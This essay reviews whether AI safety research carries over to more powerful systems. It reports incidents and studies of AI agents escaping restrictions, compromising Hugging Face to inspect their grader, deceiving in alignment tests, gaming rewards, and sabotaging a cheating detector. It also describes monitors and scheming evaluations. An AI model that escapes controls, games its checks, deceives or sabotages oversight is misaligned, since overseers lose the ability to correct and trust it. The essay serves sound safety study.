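Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order too literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no organisation would give a system important decisions before it had proved itself in less important ones, so a system that misunderstood its instructions would fail long before it could cause a catastrophe.

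OpenAI's decision to cancel the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra fits this pattern. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September 2026 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said that the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The tests found a fault before the public could use GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI withheld the model despite strong commercial reasons to release it.

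Warnings of this kind work only if people can see the failure and trace it to its cause, as Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples show. They argue that the more careful self-driving car companies have done better. Waymo leads in safety, Cruise fell behind after losing its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving business. Four companies, counting Tesla, are too few to establish a rule, but it is plausible that being careful helps, because the public can see a crash and knows whose car it was. By contrast, researchers still dispute what harm social media recommendation systems do, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that regulators have been slow to act.

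Deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well until it has enough power to do otherwise, would be at least as hard to trace as the effects of social media. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception a "mere engineering problem", though an important one. They note that developers can look inside a model and use other AI systems to detect deception. OpenAI does both. Its detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. More powerful systems then investigate anything suspicious, including the model's written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real aims. OpenAI's Pachocki told the magazine that the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to lie in their written reasoning.

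The faults that developers find are a biased sample of all faults. Suppose that ten of a company's models would deceive people when it mattered, and its tests catch nine of them. The public hears about nine warnings and nine successful corrections. The tenth model goes into use because the tests don't detect its kind of deception. The nine known cases help with the tenth only if all ten have a common cause and the company's corrections remove that cause instead of teaching models to pass the tests. A model like GPT-6.1 Astra, but with faults that stayed hidden, would have gone on sale in October without Reuters reporting a problem.

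The incidents at OpenAI give a mixed picture of how well developers learn from failures they do see. The company learned to notice an escape and limit the damage, but not to train a model that would not attempt one. After the Hugging Face incident in July, it paused some of its training and improved its security and monitoring. In September another model escaped by a different route, although its training already penalised such escapes, according to 北京商报. The new escape was less serious, however, and OpenAI detected it within minutes.

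Warnings can also arrive late. In June 2026 one of OpenAI's agents got round restrictions on an Australian government website that publishes health statistics, and the authorities learned of it only in September. TechSpot reports that OpenAI found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. A three-month delay may not matter much when the agent has done little harm, but it would matter a great deal if AI were improving as fast as the more worried forecasters expect. A better model could then be in use before anyone understood what the last one had done.

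OpenAI writes in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it doubts it can soon match the safety arguments of aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI ability. If that is right, some failures of stronger systems will have no earlier, milder version to learn from.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, because research might show that its true probability is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project replies that people dismissed the coronavirus as speculative in early 2020, because a pandemic still depended on unconfirmed assumptions. Both examples support studying an uncertain danger more closely, but the pandemic also shows that the answer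 can come too late to be useful.

The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is only weak evidence that there will never be one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will eventually cause a catastrophe, and that if it does, there was a 5% chance of it happening by now. Learning that it hasn't happened should lower their estimate only to about 49%. Most risk researchers expected the danger to come from systems stronger than any that exist, so they and the sceptics made nearly the same prediction about the years up to 2026. A long period in which AI systems had the ability and opportunity to escape human control, but did not, would be much better evidence for the sceptics.

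## What history shows about safety research outlasting its technology

People can learn from the failures of early AI systems only if the lessons still hold for later ones. Most alignment research depends on this too, because researchers study the systems they have in the hope of making much more powerful ones safe. Nobody can check this for superintelligence yet. But AI has changed a great deal since the mid-2010s, so we can check which safety research from that time is still in use.

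### Horse manure and the motor car

Jon Gauthier, an AI researcher, set out the transfer objection at length in 2018, after a workshop on technical safety research. He did not object to work on the practical faults of existing systems, such as bias or tampered training data, and he thought the most philosophical work on superintelligence could remain useful if the technology changed. He was sceptical of the work in between, which studies current methods in order to make far more powerful systems safe.

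Gauthier's analogy was the city horse. New York had more than 100,000 horses in the 1890s. Their manure blew about as dust in dry weather, flooded into ground-floor flats when it rained, and attracted flies that spread typhoid. Most of the horses lasted less than three years, and people often left the carcasses in the street. Businesses grew up to sweep crossings, cart away manure and turn dead horses into glue. A planner who wanted the city to keep growing would reasonably have invested in better waste removal. Then motor vehicles replaced the horses, bringing exhaust fumes and much deadlier drunk drivers, dangers that he thinks nobody in the age of the horse could have foreseen.

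Gauthier concluded that the problem AI safety researchers are working on may vanish, as horse manure did, or that it may remain while their solution stops working. Pedestrians still needed protection from collisions after 1900, but he says the measures used against runaway horses look nothing like airbags and stop lights.

Stop lights are a poor example for Gauthier's argument because they predate cars. London put up a gas-lit traffic signal outside Parliament in 1868, when traffic was horse-drawn, and its inventor had adapted it from railway signals. It exploded within weeks, but the idea returned with the motor car. Rules about which side of the road to drive on also predate cars. The solutions that depended on horses disappeared, but some that depended only on vehicles meeting at a junction survived.

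Some sceptics go further and argue that nobody has ever made an important technology safe before building it, because anyone who understood a machine well enough to control it would already know how to make one. The first nuclear reactor is a partial counterexample, since Enrico Fermi's team had installed control rods and an emergency shut-off before they started the chain reaction in 1942. But they had learned what they needed from a series of smaller piles that could not sustain a reaction. Their work is a better precedent for experiments on weaker AI systems than for pure theory.

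### Nine assumptions, eight years later

Gauthier listed nine features of machine learning that seemed fundamental in 2018 and guessed that most would be obsolete within decades. The table compares them with the language models of late 2026.

| Assumption in 2018 | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|
| Developers train a system first and put it to use afterwards | Mostly |
| Systems learn by reinforcement, acting one step at a time for rewards | Yes, in the later stages of training |
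| Training data come from a source that does not change | Mostly, as a working assumption |
| A system chooses from a fixed list of actions | Yes: at each step it picks one token from a fixed vocabulary |
| The designer settles in advance what each action will do | No, for agents that run programs and use websites |
| Training consists of many small adjustments, each a slight improvement | Yes |
| The system is a fixed set of adjustable numbers | Yes |
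| A system works on separate, well-defined tasks | Partly: one model takes almost any request in words |
| Probability is the basis of learning | Yes: models learn to assign probabilities to text |

By this list, the arrival of language models was a smaller change than it seemed to the public. It transformed what AI systems do but changed much less about how developers make them. Safety research that survived from 2017 to 2026 has therefore passed only a mild test, and Gauthier could fairly say that the real paradigm shift is still to come.

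The table also counts against him in one way, because the transfer objection is weakest if superintelligence arrives within a few years. It would then probably come from methods that share most of these features.

### What researchers told Kaufman in 2017

Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer, spent most of July 2017 asking AI researchers whether the risk from superintelligence deserved priority. His *Superintelligence Risk Project Update* (2017) describes three camps. His impression was that most machine learning researchers thought AGI was too distant for anyone to know what it would be like, so nobody could usefully prepare for it. Many of those trying to build AGI thought it might resemble present systems, or that lessons from present systems would carry over even if it didn't. MIRI and its supporters first wanted a theory of intelligence and decision-making that developers could use to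 build a provably safe system.

Kaufman concluded that the first two camps disagreed mainly about whether AGI would look like the systems of the day. People also disagreed about whether theory can advance without constant testing. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, told him that the deductions of people worried about AI risk were consistent with one another, but that nobody had checked them against the world. Littman argued that this probably wasn't progress, because nobody could tell whether it was.

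In the September 2017 conclusion to his *Superintelligence Risk Project*, Kaufman judged that safety work would be "moderately more efficient to do later". Better hardware and other discoveries would make the research easier, and researchers would be less likely to study something that turned out not to apply. He still wanted some people to start, and favoured slow, steady growth. Those who started would train others and keep the field from deciding that safety was someone else's responsibility, which he feared because many researchers already had a low opinion of MIRI. He also thought forecasts were unreliable enough that dangerous systems might arrive with little warning.

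Informal interviews can show what the arguments were, but not how common each view was. Kaufman's advice also depended on his belief that AGI was far off, both in time and in the technical work required. He wrote that if human-level AI were close, understanding current systems and getting them to do what people want would be "very important" and directly relevant. Progress since 2017 has greatly weakened his reason for delay.

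### Drexler on the machine that theorists imagined

Doubts about transfer apply to older theory as well as to experiments. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that writers on the risk had usually imagined a superintelligence as a single mind that chooses actions to maximise some measure of value. Economists had developed this picture as an idealised model of human decision-makers. Drexler pointed out that AI companies were instead producing a growing collection of services, such as translation, image recognition and search.

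Drexler's best example is translation. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering, yet its job would still be to turn one text into another and then stop. It would have no use for money or influence and no reason to resist being switched off, because money, influence and survival help mainly with long-term goals. Drexler expected companies to build better services by automating AI research itself, with separate systems to propose designs, test them and monitor the results. He thought general superintelligence could arrive this way, even quickly, without any single agent that seeks to improve itself. He warned that such a world would still not be safe, because it would help people with bad intentions and make it easier for somebody to build a dangerous agent.

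He was right about several things. Companies have automated a growing part of AI research, and nobody has found that language models maximise one fixed measure of value. But he argued that general agents would offer "no compelling value" beyond what services provide, and the market has favoured general models. The same model can now translate a letter, write software and spend 15 hours breaking into a simulated network. MIRI points out that companies deliberately train their models to pursue goals persistently, because customers want long tasks done.

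A limited task has not always kept a system within limits either. The OpenAI model that got through its network restrictions in September 2026 had only a search task, and it contacted an outside chatbot for help. Drexler could answer that a narrow search service would have had no means of doing so. That is a good argument for building narrow services, but they are not what companies are building. The older theory was wrong about the form AI would take, but partly right about how a system behaves when it works hard towards a goal.

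### What carried over

The clearest case of safety research that outlasted its first use began with video games. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train a system to do things that are easy to recognise but hard to define, such as a backflip. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score *r* that would predict the choices:

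probability that a person prefers A to B = σ(*r*_A − *r*_B)

Here σ is the logistic function, as in METR's curve for time horizons. If clip A scores 2 points more than clip B, the reward model predicts that people will choose A 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning then trained the system, using these scores as the reward. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach the robot its backflip.

Developers later applied the method to language models almost unchanged, replacing pairs of clips with pairs of written answers. It helped turn text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT. MIRI has a low opinion of the method's prospects but calls it the most important alignment technique in today's systems.

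The method transferred so easily because it requires only that people can compare what the system produces and that training can use a score. Neither requirement is specific to robots or games. The method should therefore fail when a system's plans are too complicated for people to judge, because their comparisons would no longer be a guide to what they want.

The method has a known weakness that carried over to language models. A system can get a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. One simulated robot in the 2017 work was supposed to grasp an object, but learned instead to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping it. Language models trained on human ratings similarly tend to flatter people and to favour style over substance.

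This problem of gaming a reward has persisted through every change of system so far. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face. According to the safety researcher Victoria Krakovna, they did so to find out how the program that graded them worked. About a thousand agents used an improvised message board to coordinate the attack. Gauthier thought the problem of specifying rewards would matter only if many of his nine assumptions held, including that the designer decides what each action will do. That assumption no longer holds for agents like these, yet the problem has become more serious, because an agent that can act on the open internet has many more ways to reach its grader.

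Other work from the period has been used less. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind published a set of small simulated worlds made of squares, each designed to test one kind of safety. In one, an agent earned points for tomatoes that looked watered, and could step on a square that made them all look watered. The researchers argued that a method which failed in such a simple world was unlikely to be safe in a complicated one. That is plausible, but developers rarely need these tests now because they can examine their language models directly on realistic work. Researchers do still ask the questions behind the tests, such as whether a system will accept being switched off and whether it behaves differently when nobody is watching.

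MIRI's theoretical programme has also had little influence on how companies train AI. Soares and Fallenstein listed its topics, which included decision theory, how to reason about mathematical facts one has not yet worked out, and how an agent could trust a successor more intelligent than itself. The programme was MIRI's main focus from 2013. Between 2017 and 2020 the institute worked mainly on alignment research that involved much more engineering, and it then made policy and public communication its first priority (MIRI, 2024). These changes do not show that the theory was wrong, and some of it may matter more for superintelligence than for any present system. Gauthier thought philosophical work was the most likely to survive a change of technology, but so far developers have got more use from an experimental method first tried on robots and games.

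### How to choose the examples fairly

Anyone looking back from 2026 for safety research that lasted will find learning from human preferences, because it is famous. The many papers that led nowhere are harder to remember, and nobody has counted them. Hindsight also makes it easy to present some early paper as the ancestor of almost any current method. Gauthier's horse manure example is also selective, since he picked a case in which the old problem vanished.

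Lists written before the outcome was known are better evidence, and Kaufman's has held up well. Kaufman doubted that the work was urgent but named a few lines of research that seemed likely to make AI safer. One was teaching systems a reward from human judgments, which Kaufman listed about three months after the robot experiments appeared and which has since become standard. The others were ways of showing how a network represents concepts and of explaining its decisions. Research on networks' internal workings has continued with new tools, and OpenAI now runs detectors on its models' internal activity, although MIRI stresses how little anyone understands of what goes on inside.

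In 2015, Scott Alexander made an earlier and more philosophical list of three problems that he expected to affect broad classes of machine. A system that learns from rewards may seize control of the reward itself. A system that decides by formal calculation may be controlled by anyone who threatens it with an enormous but very unlikely punishment. And a system may follow the literal words of an order instead of what the person meant. Reward gaming has turned out to be a lasting problem. The problem of enormous threats has hardly arisen, because language models don't make decisions by multiplying probabilities and values. Misunderstanding is less of a problem than he feared, since models usually know what people mean. But a model that understands a request may still not do what was meant, and Alexander had said that understanding alone would not be enough.

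Soares and Fallenstein's programme has had less practical use. Its three main parts were highly reliable agents, agents that tolerate their designers' errors, and the learning of human values. Only the last closely resembles a method in common use, and that method came from a different line of research. Soares and Fallenstein foresaw that their work might not prove useful, and titled one part of their discussion "What If This Work is Irrelevant?"

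These lists suggest that some early work does carry over, but they are short and other people might grade them differently, so they can't give a reliable rate. They also cover only one change, from game-playing systems to language models, and most of Gauthier's assumptions still held after it. Much less might carry over to machines that learn in some entirely new way. Researchers have begun to test smaller changes by experiment.

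### Reasons to start early anyway

Stuart Russell replied to Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work (Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, 2019). When to start depends on how long the preparations will take as well as on when the danger will arrive. Russell suggested that a better comparison would be people already planning to move to Mars without having thought about what they will breathe there.

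The asteroid comparison answers the claim that distance alone is a reason to wait, but not the transfer objection. Astronomers know what an asteroid is and how it moves, so an engineer can design a way to deflect one decades ahead. Gauthier complains that nobody knows what kind of AI is coming. Russell's own diagnosis shows the difficulty, because he traces the danger to a "standard model" in which machines pursue a fixed objective that people have specified, and Drexler's doubts about older theory apply to that model too.

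In 2015, Alexander addressed transfer more directly. His readers had asked what Alan Turing could have done in 1945 to prevent computer hacking, and suggested that Turing would have recommended locking up the punch cards. Alexander replied that early researchers can save later engineers time by working out which broad problems a machine of 2075 will have, and that they don't need to write code for it. He gave the example that people who wanted to build a faster-than-light spaceship would be glad to have discovered relativity first.

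Alexander gave three reasons not to leave this to the engineers. Systems may behave well until they become powerful enough to do otherwise, so tests on weaker ones could be misleading. Progress from the human level to far above it might take only months. And hard problems often take longer than expected. For example, the organisers of a 1956 conference hoped to make significant progress on machine language in a summer. Alexander was about 50% confident that useful research was already possible, compared with over 95% confident that humanity will eventually build human-level AI if it doesn't destroy itself first. His strongest argument was that so little had been spent on AI risk that even a moderate chance of useful results would justify spending more. By his estimate, a boxer had just earned ten times as much from one fight as people had ever spent on AI risk, though this comparison doesn't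 show how much more spending is justified.

In 2016, Paul Christiano, lead author on the 2017 paper about human preferences, argued for studying present methods. He thought there was a better than 10% chance that AGI would need no fundamentally new ideas, only larger versions of known techniques. In his view, researchers could study that kind of AGI almost as well before it existed as afterwards, because no proposal for aligning it was advanced enough for the missing details to matter.

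He also put a limit on how much value researchers could lose by not knowing the details. Suppose the right approach to alignment depends on which of several designs developers choose, and the most likely design has a 25% chance. A researcher who works on that design has a 25% chance of doing relevant work, so knowing the answer in advance would make the effort at most four times as valuable. In general, the limit is 1 divided by the probability of the most likely design. This is a good reply to the view that nobody can do anything until the design is known, but a weaker one to Gauthier, who worries about a design nobody has listed. If the known possibilities together have only a 5% chance, knowing the true design could make the work twenty or more times as valuable.

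Even so, Christiano's judgement has held up well. He argued that working with a concrete, existing kind of system was one of the best ways to make progress, even for someone who expected at least one major change later. He then helped to develop a method that became standard for a type of system that barely existed when he wrote.

### When an hour of research is worth most

Toby Ord addressed the timing of research in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. He argued that people are nearsighted about the future, and that a decade of work on one danger may be wasted if another proves worse, if the work addressed the wrong part of the problem, or if ordinary engineers would have done it anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done then was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

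Ord argued that some kinds of work benefit from an early start. Changing direction saves more effort the sooner it happens, and training and reputation last for years. An hour spent recruiting people might produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has to proceed in stages, like the floors of a skyscraper, so extra workers at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure of this last reason. In 2014, surveys put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away, so he recommended spending a decade mainly on building up the field and choosing its direction.

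A simple calculation shows how much depends on the date. Let *p* be the chance that superintelligence arrives before later research could help. In those cases only early work counts. In the remaining cases, let *q* be the chance that early work carries over to the systems that are eventually built. Then

early work counts in *p* + (1 − *p*)*q* of cases

later work counts in 1 − *p* of cases

Take *q* as 15%, a figure Kaufman used to illustrate the sort of long shot that some people find worth funding.

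| Chance that superintelligence comes too soon for later work (*p*) | Early work counts | Later work counts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32% | 80% |
| 50% | 57.5% | 50% |

If *p*, the chance that superintelligence will come too soon for later research, is 20%, later work is two and a half times as likely as early work to count. At 50%, early work is slightly more likely to count, even though its chance of carrying over is unchanged. The two are equal when *p* is about 46%. If early work never carried over, they would be equal at 50%, so someone who fully accepts the transfer objection should still start now if *p* is above 50%. The decision to start now therefore depends largely on when superintelligence will arrive.

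Ord's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) offers one way to choose *p*. He gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to take over the world, if misaligned, by 2038, and an 80% chance that it will reach that point between 3 and 100 years from the time of writing. By his estimate, *p* is about 10% for research that could produce results by 2029 and 50% for research that would take until 2038. Ord thinks planners should take the whole range seriously. He urges governments to guard against an early arrival, but suspects that people who already work on AI safety may be relying too heavily on one. He advises people who expect a long wait against projects tailored to today's companies, politics and technology, noting that large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote.

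The calculation omits a good deal, including factors that matter more than *q*. If later research is twice as productive per hour, which is one reading of Kaufman's "moderately more efficient", early work is worth more only when *p* exceeds 65%. However, Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work would be perhaps ten times as important if AI came within 15 years, because fewer people would have had time to work on the problem. Giving those cases ten times the weight lowers the threshold to 8%, though neither this multiplier nor the doubling of productivity is based on measurement.

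The formula also treats early and later work as competing, but the people who do research now will train those who do it later. It assumes that any work done now will help if superintelligence comes soon, which is too optimistic. It also leaves out the harm that safety research can do. Learning from human preferences, for example, made language models much more useful to customers, which gave companies another reason to build larger ones.

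### The same premise, and the opposite conclusion

MIRI agrees with the sceptics that present methods will not carry over to superintelligence. It compares learning from human ratings to training a tiger not to eat its keeper. The tiger learns that certain behaviour has consequences, but it doesn't come to share the keeper's wish to stay alive. MIRI also quotes OpenAI's admission in July 2023, when it set up a team to work on the problem, that "our current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence." OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later after several resignations.

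MIRI argues that tests on weaker systems can't settle the matter, because a system with no real chance of taking power is in a different situation from one with a real chance. We learn little about how a candidate for high office would use power by watching them play a board game when they know they are being watched. Researchers might one day have a theory that connects behaviour in training with behaviour afterwards, but MIRI thinks they are nowhere near one and could test it fully only once.

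A sceptic who believes that present research is useless concludes that there is no point in doing it yet, whereas MIRI concludes that nobody should build superintelligence until researchers have something better, which it thinks could take several generations. It wants governments to create an "off switch" for AI development by tracking the specialised hardware and confining advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites. In the calculation, a halt would lower *p* by giving later research time to make a difference.

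The two sides differ because only the sceptic expects that time to come without any effort. Besides timing, MIRI's conclusion depends on how dangerous a misaligned system would be and on whether governments could enforce a halt. The successful move from robots to language models is some evidence against MIRI's view that present methods have no future, but only for systems whose work people can still judge.

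## Experiments on whether safety findings carry over to other systems

The change from game-playing systems to language models altered many things at once, so it is hard to say why some safety research still applied afterwards. An experiment can change one thing and hold the rest constant. Researchers have replaced a weak model with a strong one, a deliberately built flaw with one that arose in training, and a single agent with a team of agents, and checked each time whether the earlier finding still held.

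### From weaker to stronger models

Learning from human preferences works only while people can judge the results. No superhuman model exists to test what happens when they can't, so OpenAI researchers used a small model as a stand-in for the human supervisor and a large one for the superhuman student.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, first trained the small model on correct answers to a task. It then labelled new examples, making mistakes as it went, and the researchers trained the large model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with a perfect teacher. Their measure compares the three scores:

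performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the student 70%, and the copy with the perfect teacher 80%. The student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the copy. A student that reproduced its supervisor's answers, mistakes included, would also get 60% and recover none of the gap.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, but how much better depended on the task.

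| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 tests of language, common sense and ethics | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, and up to 40% or more when the two models were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

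The last row is the worst result and matters most for alignment, because it concerns the reward models behind today's assistants.

Burns and colleagues improved some of these figures. On the language tests, they rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers even when the supervisor disagreed. This raised the share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% when the gap between the models was widest. On chess, they improved results by using a chain of models, each supervising a slightly larger one. The chain made little difference on the language tests and none on human preferences. So even within one study, a method that worked on one task often failed on another.

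Burns and colleagues give two reasons why the real problem could be harder. First, their large models were trained on human writing that already contained human-level answers, so they needed only a hint about which ability to use, but there is no similar body of superhuman answers to train on. Second, a future model may be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say, which would make human mistakes easy to copy. In the experiment, larger students copied their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller ones did. The study also measured only accuracy, and a student with its own reasons to give wrong answers would be a different kind of problem.

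Other researchers took up the design, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) still uses the same steps and the same measure. The main open question is what happens as the gap between supervisor and student widens. The share recovered fell steadily in an image-recognition test reported in *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024), but rose with the size of the student on OpenAI's language tests. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical limits on the student's errors and traces them mainly to the quality of the supervisor and to what the training rewards. It also warns against training the student too long on a weak supervisor's labels. These results don't establish which trend would apply to people supervising a superintelligence.

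Joshua Engels and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), studied games in which a weaker model oversaw a stronger one. When the stronger model led by 400 Elo points, the overseer succeeded 52% of the time in a debate, but only 9% to 14% of the time in three other games, including one that involved finding a flaw hidden in a program. The weaker side ordinarily has about a 9% chance of winning against such a lead, so being the overseer gave hardly any advantage in those three games. The overseer's success rate in debate also fell as the gap grew.

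### From built flaws to natural ones

Biologists study "model organisms" such as fruit flies and mice because they can breed them with a chosen defect. Safety researchers borrowed the term for an AI system that they deliberately give a flaw to study it. This saves them from waiting for a dangerous flaw to appear by itself. But an installed flaw may behave differently from a natural one, and may be much easier to remove.

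In the best-known example, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not mention them. The training had nothing to do with ethics or human beings, yet when the researchers asked the new model eight open-ended questions on other subjects, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. These included dangerous advice and statements that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

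As a control, Betley and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the same code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code to use in a computer security class. That copy did not become broadly misaligned, so the code alone was not enough to cause the change. A plausible explanation is that the first copy learned what sort of assistant would secretly hand over dangerous code, and then behaved like that assistant elsewhere.

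The effect has appeared in many models, but its strength varies. It was much weaker in an openly available model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and almost absent in GPT-4o mini. A later version of the study reported rates of up to 50% in a newer model. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about sport. They found it in three families of models, including one model with only half a billion parameters, which is tiny by present standards. OpenAI researchers found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour could largely reverse the change, although they already knew that the fault was there and roughly what had caused it.

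No company would train a product on secretly insecure code, so this flaw was still artificial. In November 2025, Anthropic's researchers studied a more natural flaw in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a test program stop early so that it seems to have passed. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on real tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks they knew a model could cheat on.

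The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to do worse on every broader test of misbehaviour, although nobody had trained it to misbehave. When asked to help write a program for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training, which used chat-like conversations, made it behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. The good behaviour did not transfer between settings within a single model, so a company that tested only chat behaviour would have thought the problem solved.

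The most effective remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model kept cheating, but its broader misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. This fits Betley's result with the computer security class, since in both cases the same actions did much less harm to the model's general behaviour when it had permission for them. The two experiments used different models and tasks but point to the same cause, so together they support it better than either does alone.

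The Anthropic study can't show how often reward gaming leads to broader problems in practice, because the researchers planted the documents and chose tasks that were easy to cheat on. It also doesn't cover other companies' models. Nobody arranged the attack on Hugging Face, but one incident can't show whether the mechanism was the same.

### The comparison with talking apes

Much other work on misbehaviour uses invented situations without such careful controls. Twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute think this work risks repeating the mistakes of an earlier field of research.

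In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching sign language to a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs. When Washoe saw a swan for the first time and signed "water bird", many people took it for an invented phrase. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped to go further with a chimpanzee called Nim, and recorded the sessions. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs and was a repetitive demand for an orange. Funding for the field disappeared after Terrace published his findings.

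In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) see a similar reliance on striking stories in research on scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. GPT-4 became famous for hiring a worker through TaskRabbit and pretending to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA. Fewer people heard that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser for the model.

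Summerfield and colleagues also object that some studies lack controls. In one, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it did. This is evidence that models can hide what they know, but a model that was only following instructions would have done the same. In other studies, researchers tell a model to reach a goal at all costs and also tell it to shut down, then count how often it keeps going. Summerfield and colleagues propose repeating such experiments with a harmless scenario. For example, a researcher could tell the model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If the model is just as inconsistent, the original result may be due to contradictory instructions and have little to do with survival.

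The critics also complain that nobody has clearly defined what counts as scheming, and that papers describe models as "pretending" or "willing" when a simpler account would do. They want better research because they take the danger seriously, and they don't argue that scheming is impossible or even unlikely.

Safety researchers who do this kind of work accept much of the criticism, but reply that the need for controls depends on the purpose. Measuring how often a model misbehaves requires them. But one clear demonstration may be enough to show that a model can carry out a complicated deception, provided that it could not have happened by chance. A single counterexample, even from a contrived situation, also refutes a developer's claim that a model always follows its rules. The researchers also defend describing models in terms of beliefs and wishes. They argue that even if a model is only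 playing a character, the character's aims matter because users deal with the character.

The reply about purposes is right, but it concedes that a contrived counterexample tells us little about how the model will behave in ordinary use, which is what most readers of such studies want to know. The forum post *scheming evals mislead in both directions* reaches a similar conclusion from practice, reporting that automatic measures can overstate or understate scheming and that the errors come to light only when a person reads what the model did. The ape comparison is a weaker objection to the studies of emergent misalignment than to most others, because those studies compare models that differ only in their training.

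### From one agent to many

Developers mostly train and test their models one at a time, but customers increasingly run them in teams. In 2026, Shen, Zhu and colleagues found in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* that a team can get more done than one agent while behaving worse. Later that year, in *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues looked for the cause of the worse behaviour and ways to prevent it.

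In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals, because catching enough cases meant treating at least 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each, and the others cost $500 each, so the average was at least $1,445. This let the researchers see which goal the agents gave up. They compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running the same model.

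With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than the single agent's. The drop was about 35 points for two other models, and only 1 and 5 points for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest drop, at 3 points, while the other four models lost between 12 and 17. Testing Mythos Preview's teams only on news articles would not have revealed their large drop on the hospital task.

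Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data. When they noticed harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job. Across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team on the sepsis task. Adjusting statistically for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it reduced the difference to 4 points. This adjustment can't prove what caused the gap, and on the news task the link was clear for only one model.

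The remedies are better evidence, because the researchers introduced them on purpose. In the most effective one, the manager wrote a shared document on safety, and one programmer became responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change anyone's code. This combination brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent on both tasks, except for one model on the news task, where it closed only part of the gap. Neither a group chat nor having the agents review one another's work reliably helped. All the models were Anthropic's, so the experiments don't show whether the remedy works on other companies' models.

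Those teams had a common employer. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each work for a different person and have to share something. It compared them with one agent that serves everybody, using 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models from three companies. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings.

| What the users share | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
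|---|---|---|
| A computing budget (share of the best possible value) | 64% | 30% |
| A deadline for merging code (share of the best possible value) | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's calendar (urgent patients seen in time, displaced patients rebooked) | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one user had a special request. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

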